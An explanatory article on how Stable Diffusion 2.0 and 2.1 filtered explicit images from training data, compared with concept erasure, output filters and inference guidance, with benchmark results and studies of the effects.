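# Filtering explicit images out of the training data of diffusion models

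## How the filter worked in Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1

Text-to-image generators turn a written description into a picture. Many are diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into an image step by step. They train on very large collections of captioned images that developers gather from the web, and these collections contain pornography. A generator trained on pornography can make more of it, including fake nude pictures of real people and sexual images of children. One countermeasure is to remove explicit images, those showing nudity or sexual activity, from the collection before training. Developers usually do this with a training-data filter, in which a classifier scores every image and the developer discards those whose score passes a threshold.

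Stability AI filtered explicit images out of the training data for Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1, which are open-weight models, so anyone can download their parameters, run them and modify them. Version 2.0 came out on 24 November 2022 with a strict filter. Users complained about how the model drew people, and on 7 December the company released version 2.1 with a much looser filter. Stability AI published both filter thresholds and the length of each training stage, so we can follow the filter from the classifier's score to the finished model.

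### How a diffusion model learns what to draw

A diffusion model trains on images paired with captions. The training program mixes random noise into an image, and the model estimates that noise from the noisy image and its caption. The program compares the estimate with the noise it added and adjusts the model's weights to shrink the difference. Training minimises the average of ‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, t, c)‖², where ε is the noise, z_t is the image with noise of strength t mixed in, c is the encoded caption and ε_θ is the model's estimate. Once trained, the model can start from pure noise and subtract a little of its estimate at a time until a picture is left.

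Stable Diffusion does all this on a compressed copy of the image. According to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2-1-base Model Card*, an encoder shrinks each side by a factor of eight, so a picture of 512 by 512 pixels becomes a 64 by 64 grid with four numbers at each point.

The caption reaches the image model through a text encoder, a separate network that turns words into numbers. Stable Diffusion uses the pretrained text encoder of a CLIP model, a design that OpenAI released in 2021. CLIP models train on image-text pairs until a picture and a fitting caption receive similar lists of numbers, known as embeddings. The text encoder stays fixed while the image model trains. It determines which words the image model can tell apart, and the image model learns what to draw in response from its training images.

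Removing a kind of image from the training data should weaken the model's ability to draw it, because training only corrects errors on images in the collection. Without nudes, training doesn't adjust the weights to render nudity accurately, however well the text encoder represents the word "nude". The model may still combine what it learned from related images, such as those of swimwear and classical sculpture, so filtering isn't guaranteed to remove the ability entirely.

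OpenAI's GLIDE, an older generator, provides a cruder version of the same experiment. OpenAI publicly released only versions trained without pictures of humans or hate symbols, and Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022), in *LAION-5B*, describe those versions as incapable of generating humans. They tried to restore the ability by fine-tuning, which means training the finished model further on other data. The main run used about 25 million image-text pairs and eight graphics processors. Beaumont (2022), in the dataset's web announcement, also titled *LAION-5B*, reports that it worked. Removing a whole class of images therefore took away the ability to draw it, and a fairly small amount of further training brought it back. However, GLIDE's developers had removed all pictures of people, while a filter for explicit images leaves most of them in, along with most of what a model needs to learn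 about bodies.

### LAION-5B and its classifier

Stable Diffusion's training images come from LAION-5B, a dataset of 5.85 billion image-text pairs that the non-profit LAION released in March 2022. LAION started from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and looked for images with alt-text, the short description a web page can attach to an image. It computed CLIP embeddings for each image and its text and dropped the pairs whose embeddings matched poorly. That step cut about 50 billion candidates to just under 6 billion, of which 2.32 billion have English text. LAION distributes links and captions, and users download the images themselves.

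LAION tagged most of the offensive material and left it in, so that each user could decide what to exclude. One of the tags is punsafe, the estimated probability, from 0 to 1, that an image is unsafe. A small classifier computes this score from the image's CLIP embedding, a list of 768 numbers, rather than directly from the pixels. NVIDIA's *nemo_curator.models.nsfw*, the documentation of a data-filtering tool that includes a version of the classifier, gives the layer sizes as 64, 512, 256 and 1. Because the embedding already summarises the image, a network this small can score billions of images with little computation. The classifier doesn't use the caption, and *Into the LAIONs Den*, a 2023 audit of hateful content in LAION's datasets, found that filtering on the image score alone leaves some hateful text in place.

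The classifier's training examples determine what counts as unsafe. Schuhmann and colleagues describe about 682,000 images in five categories: "neutral", "drawing", "porn", "hentai" (pornographic anime) and "sexy". A copy of the classifier's training script on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, groups "sexy" with "porn" and "hentai" as unsafe. Punsafe therefore estimates the probability that an image belongs to a category broader than nudity. A picture of a clothed person in a suggestive pose can correctly get a high score, and a developer who wants to remove only explicit images will lose it too.

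Beaumont reports that the classifier was right 96.1% of the time on a hand-labelled test set of 3,000 images, half of them unsafe. In LAION-5B itself, it scores 2.9% of the English-language images above 0.5, and between 3% and 3.3% of the rest. Its error rate on harmless web images must be lower than the 3.9% in the test, because at that rate the mistakes alone would outnumber all the images it flags in the English part. This is probably because the test set holds more borderline cases than the web does. Even a false positive rate of 1% would mean wrongly removing some 22 million harmless images from the English part, a third of all those flagged there.

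Those figures are for a threshold of 0.5. Beaumont notes that other thresholds give a different balance between catching unsafe images and keeping harmless ones. Stability AI used thresholds near both ends of the range.

### The training record

For version 2.0, Stability AI kept only images with a punsafe score below 0.1, a setting that its model card labels "conservative". It also required a score of at least 4.5 from a second classifier that rates how attractive a picture is. Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v2-base Model Card* confirms that the company trained the base model from scratch on this set. That matters because no earlier exposure to explicit images could linger in the weights. The later models all continue from that base:

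| Model | Continues from | Training steps | Punsafe threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 base (512 pixels) | nothing | 550,000 at 256 pixels, then 850,000 at 512 | 0.1 |
| 2.0 (768 pixels) | 2.0 base | 150,000, then 140,000 at 768 pixels | 0.1 |
| 2.1 base (512 pixels) | 2.0 base | 220,000 | 0.98 |
| 2.1 (768 pixels) | 2.0 (768 pixels) | 55,000, then 155,000 | 0.1, then 0.98 |

Each step updates the weights once, using a batch of 2,048 images according to the model card. The 768-pixel version of 2.1 trained for 1.9 million steps in total, and the last 155,000, or about 8%, used the looser filter. For the 512-pixel version, the share was about 14%. Before that, both versions trained only on the strictly filtered set, and most of what they learned about human bodies came from it.

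In that sense version 2.1 is only a partial reversal. It is also partial because a threshold of 0.98 still removes the images the classifier is most certain about, which are likely to include the most explicit pornography. But the share of steps understates how much the change could affect the model. At 2,048 images per step, the model sees more than 300 million images in 155,000 steps, counting repeats. That is over ten times the number of pairs used to restore GLIDE's ability to draw humans. Late training can change a model considerably, so the step counts alone cannot show how much ability to draw nudity returned. Tests that count nudity in the outputs of the 2.x models measure this more directly.

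The model card for version 2.1 is inconsistent about the filter's threshold. Its paragraph on training data still gives the old value of 0.1, and the correct value, 0.98, appears only in the introduction and the list of training stages. Microsoft's catalogue page for the 768-pixel model, *stabilityai-stable-diffusion-2-1*, contains the same mismatch.

### What moving the threshold does

The effect of going from 0.1 to 0.98 is easiest to follow with numbers. The ones below are invented. Take a collection of one million images, of which 30,000 are explicit and 970,000 harmless, and suppose that the classifier's scores fall out like this:

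| Invented example | Threshold 0.1 | Threshold 0.98 |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit images removed | 29,700 | 18,000 |
| Explicit images missed | 300 | 12,000 |
| Harmless images removed (false positives) | 50,000 | 1,000 |
| Explicit share of what remains | about 1 in 3,000 | about 1 in 80 |

At a threshold of 0.1, the filter removes 99% of the explicit images, but well over half of the images it removes are harmless. Raising the threshold to 0.98 keeps another 49,000 harmless images, but also another 11,700 explicit ones. The share of explicit images is still lower than in the unfiltered dataset, where it was 1 in 33.

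The 50,000 false positives look minor next to 970,000 harmless images. They would not be a random sample, however. Landscapes and kitchens score near zero, and the harmless pictures that score above 0.1 are mostly those with something in common with pornography, which usually means a person with some skin showing. Suppose that 200,000 of the harmless images show people and that 45,000 of the false positives are among them. The strict filter then removes 5% of the harmless images but more than a fifth of the harmless pictures of people. (Audits of such classifiers find that the loss is uneven among people too, with women's images going more often.)

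The filter used for Stable Diffusion 2.0 seems to have removed many harmless images of people. Stability AI acknowledged in *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) that it had "dramatically cut down on the number of people in the dataset" and that users had to work harder to get comparable pictures of people. Version 2.1 raised the filter's threshold from 0.1 to 0.98, which the company said still removed adult content but with fewer false positives. Fewer false positives are to be expected, since a higher threshold on the same classifier can only remove fewer images. The claim about adult content is generous, because the change also admits any explicit image that scores between the two thresholds, which the announcement does not mention.

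### The reasons and the reactions

Emad Mostaque, Stability AI's founder, used the chat service Discord to defend the strict filter. Diffusion models can combine things that never appeared together in training, such as an astronaut and a horse. A model that has learned to draw both children and sexual content can therefore produce sexual images of children, even without any in its training data. Mostaque wrote that an open model has to leave out one of the two: "get rid of the kids or get rid of the nsfw". ("NSFW", not safe for work, is the usual label for explicit material.) The Verge quoted the exchange in *Stable Diffusion made copying artists and generating porn harder* (2022).

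Much of the argument for the filter depends on the model being open. A company that runs a generator on its own servers can refuse prompts and check finished images. Once it has published the weights, users can switch off such checks, and the only restriction that stays with the model is what it never learned. But users can also teach it new things. In The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests*, disappointed users are told that they can fine-tune explicit content back in, and Mostaque adds that putting material into a trained model is much easier than taking it out. Elsewhere he likened the base model to a pizza base to which anyone can add toppings. That is a sensible way to run an open project, but it means that the filter makes abuse harder without ruling it out. Version 1 also remained available to anyone who preferred it.

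There was also a more direct reason to worry about children. In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION-5B contained links to child sexual abuse material. LAION acknowledged that the links had slipped through separate filters meant to catch such material, and withdrew the dataset. Anyone who had downloaded the dataset could already reach some of the illegal images, whereas Mostaque's argument assumed that the danger came from a model combining two kinds of legal images.

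Many users objected on principle. One user on the Stable Diffusion forum on Reddit called the removal "censorship" and argued that in an open-source project the choice belongs to the end user. The group behind Unstable Diffusion, a community model for explicit images, planned to raise money for generators without restrictions. According to The Decoder, Mostaque answered that no critic had given a good reason to publish a model that contained both children and explicit content. Others complained about quality, and the company acted on those complaints rather than the objections on principle. Weights & Biases' *Stable Diffusion 2.1*, a note from the week version 2.1 was released, presents the new version as a response to criticism of how 2.0 generated humans.

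### The change of text encoder

It is hard to say how much of the disappointment was due to the filter, because Stability AI changed the text encoder in the same release. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion 2.0 Release* explains that the new version replaced OpenAI's CLIP, used in version 1, with OpenCLIP, which LAION had developed with the company's support. A new encoder turns the same words into different numbers, so prompts that users had refined over months stopped working. The most famous example was "in the style of Greg Rutkowski", a reference to a fantasy artist, which users added to almost any prompt to make the image look better.

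Many users suspected that the company had deleted artists' work from the data. Mostaque denied it and blamed the new encoder, because OpenAI's undisclosed training data had contained many artists and celebrities and LAION's did not. Fortune (2022) also attributed the loss of explicit images to cleaned training data and the loss of artists and celebrities to the way the software encodes text. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Stable Diffusion 2 Is Not What Users Expected—Or Wanted* instead claims that Stability AI stripped famous artists' names from the image labels, but offers no evidence. Mostaque's explanation is more likely, because it fits what happened to Rutkowski prompts, and the developer Willison (2022) also attributed their failure to the new encoder. However, Mostaque had a motive to play down any deliberate removal, since artists were threatening the industry with lawsuits, and did not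 answer when The Verge asked whether legal risk had prompted the changes.

Comparing version 1 with version 2.0 is weak evidence of the filter's effect, because the text encoder changed too. A worse picture of a person might result from missing training images, the different encoder, or a user who has not yet learned to write prompts for it. Comparing 2.0 with 2.1 is more informative, because the filter's threshold changed while the encoder stayed the same. Stability AI reported better anatomy and hands in 2.1, as one would expect if the stricter filter had caused the problems. But 2.1 also had up to 220,000 more training steps, and the company supported its claim with selected pictures. A fair test would have trained 2.0 for the same number of extra steps at the old threshold and compared the result with 2.1. Researchers later did something closer to this with models they trained for the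 purpose.

When Stable Diffusion 3 generated badly distorted bodies in 2024, some users again blamed the removal of adult images from the training data, 404 Media reported.

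## Filtering compared with concept erasure and output filters

Developers filter training data before they train the model, so changing the filter means training the model again. Other methods leave the training data unchanged and act after training. Concept erasure changes the trained model's weights so that it no longer produces explicit content. Inference guidance steers the model away from such content while it generates an image, and an output filter checks finished images and blocks the explicit ones.

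### Output filters

OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) describes an output filter for DALL·E 3, an image generator that OpenAI runs on its own servers. A CLIP image encoder turns each finished picture into an embedding, and a small additional model computes a safety score from it. OpenAI kept the encoder's weights fixed and trained only the small model. LAION's punsafe classifier has nearly the same design, but developers apply it to training images instead of finished ones. A false positive in an output filter withholds one picture from a user, whereas a false positive in a training-data filter removes an example from the training set. The operator of an output filter can also change the threshold without retraining the generator.

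Most of the work went into the classifier's training labels. OpenAI first labelled images according to whether a text classifier had flagged the prompt, but flagged prompts could still produce harmless pictures. It then relabelled the images with the help of a Microsoft image classifier, after checking 1,024 of them by hand to find a suitable threshold. To help the classifier catch pictures with only a small explicit area, OpenAI made training examples by pasting explicit images into a fifth of the area of harmless ones. It also pasted harmless images into harmless ones so that the classifier would not just learn to detect pasting.

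After all the changes, the classifier caught 50 of 64 especially hard images, up from 1. On another internal test, its false positive rate fell from 22.3% to 10.4%, but it still missed about one explicit image in eight. OpenAI had also filtered the training data, though more loosely than for DALL·E 2, and an early version of the model could still produce sexual content.

### Inference guidance

A text-to-image model usually makes two noise estimates at each step, one with the prompt and one without. The difference points towards what the prompt describes, and the program exaggerates it so that the picture fits the prompt better. *Safe Latent Diffusion* (Schramowski, Brack and colleagues, 2023) adds a third estimate for a text listing unwanted content, such as nudity and violence, and pushes the picture away from it. The method applies this push only where the prompt is leading towards that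 content, and only after the first few steps, to keep other changes small.

When DALL·E 3's output filter flags an image, the system runs the prompt again and uses the same classifier to guide generation away from images that would trigger the filter. OpenAI reports that the launch version produced unintended sexual content 0.7% of the time when given prompts chosen to provoke it.

### Concept erasure

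Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, build a similar push into the weights. Their method, Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), needs only the name of the concept and no training images. It uses two copies of the trained model. One stays frozen, and the other trains until its estimates match this target:

ε_θ(z_t, t, c) ← ε_θ*(z_t, t) − η[ε_θ*(z_t, t, c) − ε_θ*(z_t, t)]

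Here θ are the weights of the edited copy and θ* are those of the frozen original. The partly denoised image is z_t, its noise level is t, and c is the encoded name of the concept, such as "nudity". The left side is the edited model's noise estimate when it receives that word. On the right, ε_θ*(z_t, t) is the original's estimate without any text, and ε_θ*(z_t, t, c) is its estimate with the word. The bracket is therefore what the word adds to the original's estimate, and the target subtracts that amount, multiplied by a strength setting η.

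In an invented example, the original estimates 0.2 at one point in the image without text and 0.5 with "nudity", so the word adds 0.3. The target is then 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1 with η = 1, or 0.2 − 0.9 = −0.7 with η = 3. In each training step, the edited copy generates a partly finished picture of the concept, the frozen copy produces the two estimates, and the program adjusts the edited copy's weights to bring its estimate closer to the target. ESD repeats this 1,000 times, with one image per step.

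To erase an artist's style, the researchers edit only the layers that connect the picture to the words of the prompt, which leaves other styles mostly intact. To erase nudity, they edit the model's other layers, because a prompt can lead to a nude picture without mentioning nudity.

Other methods train the model to replace the unwanted concept with something else. In *Selective Amnesia* (Heng and Soh, 2023), the developer chooses the replacement. The method also trains on the model's own images of other things and penalizes changes to the weights that matter most for generating them.

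Unlike filtering, the concept-erasure method ESD works only if the model has already learned the concept, because it uses what the original model learned about nudity to steer the edited model away from it.

### Counting nudity in the pictures

The usual test for these methods is Inappropriate Image Prompts (I2P), a benchmark that Schramowski and colleagues published with their guidance method. It contains 4,703 prompts, written by real users, that tend to make models generate inappropriate images, sometimes when the user didn't ask for them. To count nudity, researchers often run the images through NudeNet, a program that detects exposed body parts.

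In 2023 Gandikota and colleagues used I2P to compare Stable Diffusion 1.4, whose developers had not excluded explicit images, with version 2.0 and with a copy of 1.4 modified by ESD. In *Safe and Reliable Diffusion Models via Subspace Projection* (2025), Chen, Zhu and colleagues ran a similar test of their own erasure method, SAFER, which removes the part of the encoded prompt that corresponds to the unwanted concept.

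| Test | Prompts | What it counts | Version 1.4 | Version 2.x | 1.4 after erasure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gandikota and colleagues | all 4,703 | images with exposed body parts | 796 | 417 (2.0) | 134 (ESD) |
| Chen, Zhu and colleagues | those with a nudity level above 70 | exposed body parts | 376 | 197 (2.1) | 58 (ESD), 22 (SAFER) |

The totals differ because the later test uses fewer prompts and counts body parts, so one picture can count several times. (The separate counts for version 1.4 add up to 385, not the published 376.) The proportions are very similar, with the 2.x model at about 52% of version 1.4's count in both tests and ESD at 15% to 17%. That agreement is partly coincidence, because version 2.1 had a much looser filter than 2.0.

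NudeNet also counts armpits, bellies and feet, so its totals understate the difference in explicit content between the models. In the later test, the most explicit content fell by much more than half between versions 1.4 and 2.1. Detections of exposed female breasts fell from 116 to 29 and those of genitals from 18 to 2, while those of feet rose from 31 to 46.

*Comprehensive Evaluation and Analysis for NSFW Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found a far smaller effect using I2P and three other sets of prompts. Its detector, a model that answers questions about pictures, found 12% less nudity from version 2.1 than from 1.4 on I2P, and only 4% less across all four sets. On a small set of prompts built from templates, version 2.1 produced 16% more by the same measure. The detector's keywords for nudity include "seductive", so it may also count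 suggestive pictures of clothed people, most of which a filter as loose as 2.1's would have left in the training data.

The researchers also had people label the pictures from version 1.4, and NudeNet agreed with their labels 81.8% of the time. Since 16% of the pictures contained nudity, NudeNet mislabelled more pictures than contained nudity. Its totals may still be roughly right if the mistakes cancel out. People found nudity in 15.5% of the I2P pictures, or about 730, which is close to the 796 in the ESD test.

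The prompts also complicate any comparison between versions 1 and 2. Users wrote them for earlier models, so some of the drop may come from version 2's different text encoder. Comparing version 1.4 with an erased copy of it largely avoids this problem.

Chen, Chen and colleagues tested 13 erasure and guidance methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4. ESD reduced nudity on I2P by 72% when it targeted only the word "nudity". When it targeted 14 keywords for nudity, violence and horror at once, it reduced unsafe images across the four sets by only 5%. On the same task, the strongest setting of Safe Latent Diffusion reduced them by 92%. No method did well on every measure, and those that removed more unsafe content often produced worse pictures.

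### Cost and side effects

Gandikota and colleagues say that training Stable Diffusion 2.0 on filtered data took 150,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one hour of work by one graphics processor). They cite the model card of version 1.4, so the figure is only a rough guide for 2.0. Chen, Chen and colleagues timed ESD's 1,000 update steps at less than eight minutes on one processor, which is about a millionth of that processor time.

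Heng and Soh argue against filtering because each newly unwanted concept would require another full training run. This objection is fair if a developer already has a model and discovers a problem with it. But a developer who is about to train a new model has to do a full training run anyway. Filtering then adds only the work of scoring the images, and LAION had already scored its own. Output filters and guidance avoid retraining the generator but add some computation for every picture it generates.

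Erasure has a cost in quality, which grows with its strength. Gandikota and colleagues erased nudity at three strengths and had each model draw ten kinds of object, including churches, golf balls and parachutes. An image classifier then tried to recognise the objects:

| Strength η | Nudity erased | Loss of object accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 7% |
| 3 | 88% | 14% |
| 10 | 92% | 34% |

Raising the strength from 1 to 10 removes about half of the remaining nudity but makes the accuracy loss nearly five times as large.

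Golf balls are an easy test, however, because erasing nudity is more likely to damage pictures of people. In *Co-occurring Associated Retained Concepts in Diffusion Unlearning*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) prompted each model for pictures of a person and had CLIP choose the best label from "person" and 80 unrelated objects. CLIP chose "person" for 97% of the pictures from the original model and 89% after ESD. It did so for only 36% after AdvUnlearn, which trains against prompts designed to bring the concept back, and 11% after STEREO, another method meant to resist recovery.

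Human counts broadly support these scores, although STEREO's pictures often did contain people, in barely recognisable form. The result for AdvUnlearn is less certain. Kim and colleagues report that the ranking held when they repeated the scoring with a different image-text model, but their table gives AdvUnlearn the highest score under that model, 0.80, which may be a misprint.

The paper's own method, ReCARE, scored 94% and also resisted recovery attempts, so the damage is avoidable. A strict training-data filter also struggles to remove nudity without harming pictures of people.

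### Durability in open-weight models

Stable Diffusion 1 came with an output filter, but users could switch it off, just as they can switch off inference guidance. Schramowski and colleagues found that a public website was already generating pictures that the filter would have withheld. A company that keeps its model closed can keep the filter on, but it may choose not to. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) cites Grok, a closed model from xAI, which generated 7,751 sexualised images in an hour at its peak in January 2026.

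Erasure changes the model's weights, so users can't simply turn it off, which was a main reason for developing ESD. But erased concepts can often be recovered. In tests by Kim and colleagues, a model treated with ESD produced nudity in 3% of ordinary attempts and 53% of attempts under the most effective attack. The untreated model produced it in 57% under the same attack, so much of the treated model's knowledge of nudity had evidently survived. Newer methods may hold up better. Kamachee and colleagues cite one that withstood up to 2,500 steps of fine-tuning on explicit images.

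A model that saw few explicit images in training has less to recover, though fine-tuning can undo much of the filter's benefit.

### Evidence from use

Benchmarks measure what a model generates from a fixed list of prompts, but not whether people choose it to make explicit images. To study that choice, Kamachee and colleagues used data from Civitai, a website where users share fine-tuned models and the images they make with them. They searched for "nsfw", "nude" and "naked" among images from three generations of Stable Diffusion, and counted the fine-tuned models tagged as explicit. The third generation, SDXL, came out in July 2023.

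| | 1.x | 2.x | SDXL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hits for the three search terms | over 179,000 | 128 | over 300,000 |
| Explicit fine-tuned models | 37,075 | 186 | 19,015 |
| Ratio of explicit to other fine-tuned models | 0.49 | 0.20 | 0.69 |

The first two rows overstate the effect because version 2 was unpopular for every purpose. Dividing the number of explicit models by the ratio gives the number of other models, about 75,700 for 1.x and 930 for 2.x. Version 2 therefore has about 80 times fewer other models than version 1, as well as about 200 times fewer explicit ones. After allowing for general popularity, explicit models are only about two and a half times rarer for version 2.

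That adjustment probably goes too far. Version 2 was unpopular partly because of the filter, since some people avoided it because they wanted explicit images and others because it drew people badly. One Reddit user quoted in the study wrote that 2.0 was "abandoned because it can not generate any NSFW content". The gap is also much larger in the picture counts than in the model counts. Explicit pictures from 2.x are at least 1,400 times rarer than those from 1.x, compared with an 80-fold difference in other models. But nobody can make the same adjustment for pictures without a count of harmless ones.

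SDXL is weaker evidence for the argument than it seems. Kamachee and colleagues infer that Stability AI went back to training on explicit images, but the SDXL technical report gives no details on this. The inference rests partly on the rise in explicit use, so that rise can't also serve as independent evidence of what happens without a filter. The researchers also note that changes in architecture and in users' preferences may have contributed to the pattern.

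The counts also don't show that the filter reduced the total amount of explicit material, since users who wanted such images could stay with version 1. Kamachee and colleagues respond to this kind of objection by arguing that obstacles matter even when people can get around them, particularly since many people who make fake nudes of real people are minors with little technical skill. That is plausible, but an obstacle in one model does little while an equally convenient model without it is easily available.

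Wan 2.x, Alibaba's family of open-weight video generators, is an apparent counterexample. Alibaba reports scoring all the training data for explicit content and filtering out inappropriate material. Yet among ten popular families of video models, Wan accounted for 62% of the explicit models that Kamachee and colleagues found on Civitai and an archive of the site, and for 94% of the explicit videos on Civitai.

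Wan's general popularity helps explain its large share of explicit videos. It also accounted for 41% of the non-explicit models and 91% of the non-explicit videos, so its share of explicit videos is barely higher than its share of videos overall. On Reddit, however, it had 40% of the explicit search hits and only 16% of the rest. Wan shows that a model can be widely used for explicit content even if its developer reports filtering the training data. It is weak evidence about strict filters, because Alibaba has published neither its threshold nor an estimate of how much explicit material remained, and did not answer the researchers' questions. Fine-tuning may also explain much of the explicit use, since Civitai hosts thousands of add-ons that adapt video models for such content.

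## Models trained with and without unsafe images

In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of filtering by training versions of the same generator that differed only in their training images. The generator has 1.2 billion parameters and is closely related to diffusion models. In the main experiment, every version trained for 100,000 steps.

The study covers unsafe images, a wider class than explicit ones. A classifier called LlavaGuard checked the training set against nine categories, including nudity, sexual content, violence, hate, weapons and self-harm. It flagged 96,000 of 7.94 million images, or 1.2%. The researchers removed all of these for one version of the model. For others they added duplicates of the unsafe images until these made up 5% or 9.6% of the set, or trained on smaller sets. Each finished model generated 10,000 pictures, 1,000 from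 safe prompts and 9,000 from adversarial prompts, which are meant to draw unsafe content. LlavaGuard then judged the pictures:

| Training images | Unsafe share | Number of unsafe images | Unsafe pictures generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.8 million | 0% | 0 | 16.6% |
| 7.9 million | 1.2% | 96,000 | 20.6% |
| 8.2 million | 5% | 412,000 | 25.5% |
| 8.6 million | 9.6% | 829,000 | 26.4% |
| 1 million | 1.2% | 12,100 | 21.5% |
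| 100,000 | 1.2% | 1,200 | 23.5% |
| 1 million | 9.6% | 96,000 | 26.2% |

More unsafe training images led to more unsafe generated pictures, though the effect levelled off above 5%. Three other classifiers also labelled the pictures. The four gave different rates of unsafe pictures, ranging from 9.2% to 19.3% for the filtered model, but all ranked the models trained on about 8 million images in the same order.

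With safe prompts, about 1% of the pictures were unsafe regardless of the model's training data. With adversarial prompts, the rate rose from 18.3% for the filtered model to 29.2% for the model trained on the most unsafe images. Many of the adversarial prompts came from ordinary users of sites such as Civitai, rather than from skilled attackers.

### Share, number and type of unsafe images

With the same 96,000 unsafe images, the rate was 26.2% for a training set of 1 million images and 20.6% for a set of 7.9 million. When the researchers kept the share of unsafe images at 1.2% and cut the set from 7.9 million to 1 million, the rate hardly changed. The share of unsafe images therefore seems to matter more than their number. The rate did rise when the set was cut to 100,000 images, perhaps because such a small set lacks variety.

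All these models trained for the same number of steps, so those with a higher share of unsafe images also trained on unsafe images more often. To separate the two effects, Friedrich and colleagues trained a model with 0.6% unsafe images for twice as long. Its rate rose only from 18.4% to 18.8%. This was a single run, but it suggests that a filter that catches a given fraction of unsafe images works about as well on a large dataset as on a small one.

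The model trained with 0.6% unsafe images represents a filter that misses half of them. On a subset of 4,000 prompts, the rate was 20.0% with all the unsafe images, 18.4% with half of them and 15.6% with none. Removing the first half lowered the rate by 1.6 points, and removing the rest lowered it by another 2.7. Each rate has a sampling error of about 0.6 points, so the exact split is uncertain, but the results favour strict filters over loose ones.

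Filtering reduced the share of explicit pictures by about a third. LlavaGuard classed 7.7% of the pictures from the model trained on data with 1.2% unsafe images as nudity or sexual content, compared with 5.1% of those from the filtered model. These two categories made up 42% of the unsafe training images but accounted for about 65% of the total drop in unsafe pictures. Weapons and drugs made up 37.5% of the unsafe training images but accounted for only a fifth of the drop.

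When the unsafe share rose from 0% to 9.6%, nudity increased the most, and violence increased by more points than sexual content. The added duplicates had also changed the mix of categories, however, which makes these increases harder to compare. Across all seven models, nudity and sexual content followed the unsafe share most closely, while hate and self-harm showed no clear relationship to it. The researchers suggest that a model has to learn from examples what a naked body looks like, whereas whether a scene is hateful depends more on context.

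### Why unsafe output remains

A model trained without any of the flagged images still produced unsafe pictures 16.6% of the time. One possible reason is that LlavaGuard missed some unsafe training images. A test of this explanation kept only the images that all four classifiers labeled safe, which removed another 14.7% of the training set. The rate fell to 13.6%.

They also argue that missed images are too rare to explain the remaining unsafe output, because only 1.0% of the images in the supposedly clean set were flagged by most of the other classifiers. That argument is weak, since a share of 1.2% was enough to add four points in their main experiment. The stricter filter is better evidence, because it removed those images too and most of the unsafe output remained.

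It is less clear that the stricter filter helped at all. When the researchers repeated the experiment with five training runs and five sets of random starting noise, the rate for the ordinary filtered model ranged from 11.4% to 20.1%. A single result of 13.6% is well within that range. The average over the repeats was 17.7% with filtering and 21.8% without, so the main effect holds up. (The published grid of repeats has the same numbers in its first row and first column, which may be a copying error.)

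Another possible reason is that all the training images came from other image generators. The researchers therefore trained a model on 1.5 million real photographs that LlavaGuard classified as safe. Its rate was higher, at 23.1%. They did not train a matching model on unfiltered photographs, so the study measures the benefit of filtering only for synthetic images. This gap matters because Stable Diffusion's training images came from the web.

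The text encoder explains part of the remainder. The filtered model's rate was 14.7% with an ordinary CLIP encoder and 9.6% with SafeCLIP, a version retrained to stop representing unsafe concepts. But the rate did not fall when the researchers kept the original encoder and removed the part of its output that best separated unsafe prompts from safe ones.

Friedrich and colleagues conclude that the image model probably combines harmless things into unsafe pictures. A model that has learned to draw people, kitchen knives and red paint might produce a picture of a stabbing without any example of one in its training data. Mostaque's argument for filtering Stable Diffusion 2.0 relied on the same ability. The conclusion is plausible, but the researchers reached it by ruling out other explanations and did not trace how the model produced any particular picture. They also found that whether a prompt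 produces an unsafe picture depends heavily on chance. When they ran 256 prompts 16 times each on the filtered model, 40% of the prompts produced an unsafe picture in some attempts but not others, and only 2% did so every time.

### Fine-tuning and newer models

Developers usually fine-tune a model before they release it, often on attractive pictures. Friedrich and colleagues did this with about 3,000 images that all four classifiers considered safe. The filtered model's rate rose from 16.6% to 25.3%, while the rate of the model trained with 1.2% unsafe images rose less, from 20.6% to 26.6%. The advantage of filtering therefore shrank from 4.0 points to 1.3. The advantage over the model trained with 9.6% unsafe images shrank proportionally less, from 9.8 points to 6.9.

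Since the new images were safe, they could not have taught the model unsafe content directly. The researchers suggest that fine-tuning made the pictures more realistic and that classifiers flag realistic pictures more often. If so, part of the rise occurred because the model got better at drawing things it could already draw.

The same explanation may apply to their survey of 17 open-weight models released between October 2022 and early 2026. On the same prompts, the share of unsafe images rose by about six percentage points a year. Hate and self-harm rose fastest, while nudity stayed flat. This pattern would fit if developers were filtering out explicit images but leaving in most other unsafe ones. Many developers do not disclose their training data, however, so this cannot be confirmed from the survey.

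### The cost in quality

Filtering made little difference to image quality in this experiment. Each model generated 30,000 pictures from everyday captions. Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the overall statistics of generated and real pictures, was 28.1 with filtering and 27.9 without (lower is better). The models also scored nearly the same on CLIPScore, which rates how well a picture fits its caption, and ImageReward, which predicts how much people will like it.

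Stability AI, by contrast, said that its strict filter had made it harder to generate good pictures of people. The two findings may well be compatible, though the reasons below are inferences that nobody has tested directly.

The filters differ most obviously in how much they removed. Friedrich and colleagues removed 1.2% of their images, including only about 0.5% for nudity or sexual content. Stability AI's threshold of 0.1 must have removed more than the 2.9% of LAION-5B's English-language images that score above 0.5, and perhaps far more. *Haste Makes Waste?* (2026) reports that a threshold of 0.2 removes just under a tenth of the images in LAION-Pop, a selected subset of LAION-5B. The four-classifier filter in *No Safe Dose* removed a comparable share, but the published quality scores do not cover that filter.

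The quality measures may also be too coarse to detect harm from filtering. The model trained on 100,000 images had a better FID (26.5) than the one trained on 7.9 million (27.9). Since FID did not worsen with almost 99% fewer training images, it is unlikely to reveal the effect of losing 1.2%. Another measure, based on a different image-recognition model, did detect the lack of variety in the smallest set and also showed no harm from filtering. A large general loss of quality is therefore unlikely, but filtering could still have damaged the model's images of one kind of subject.

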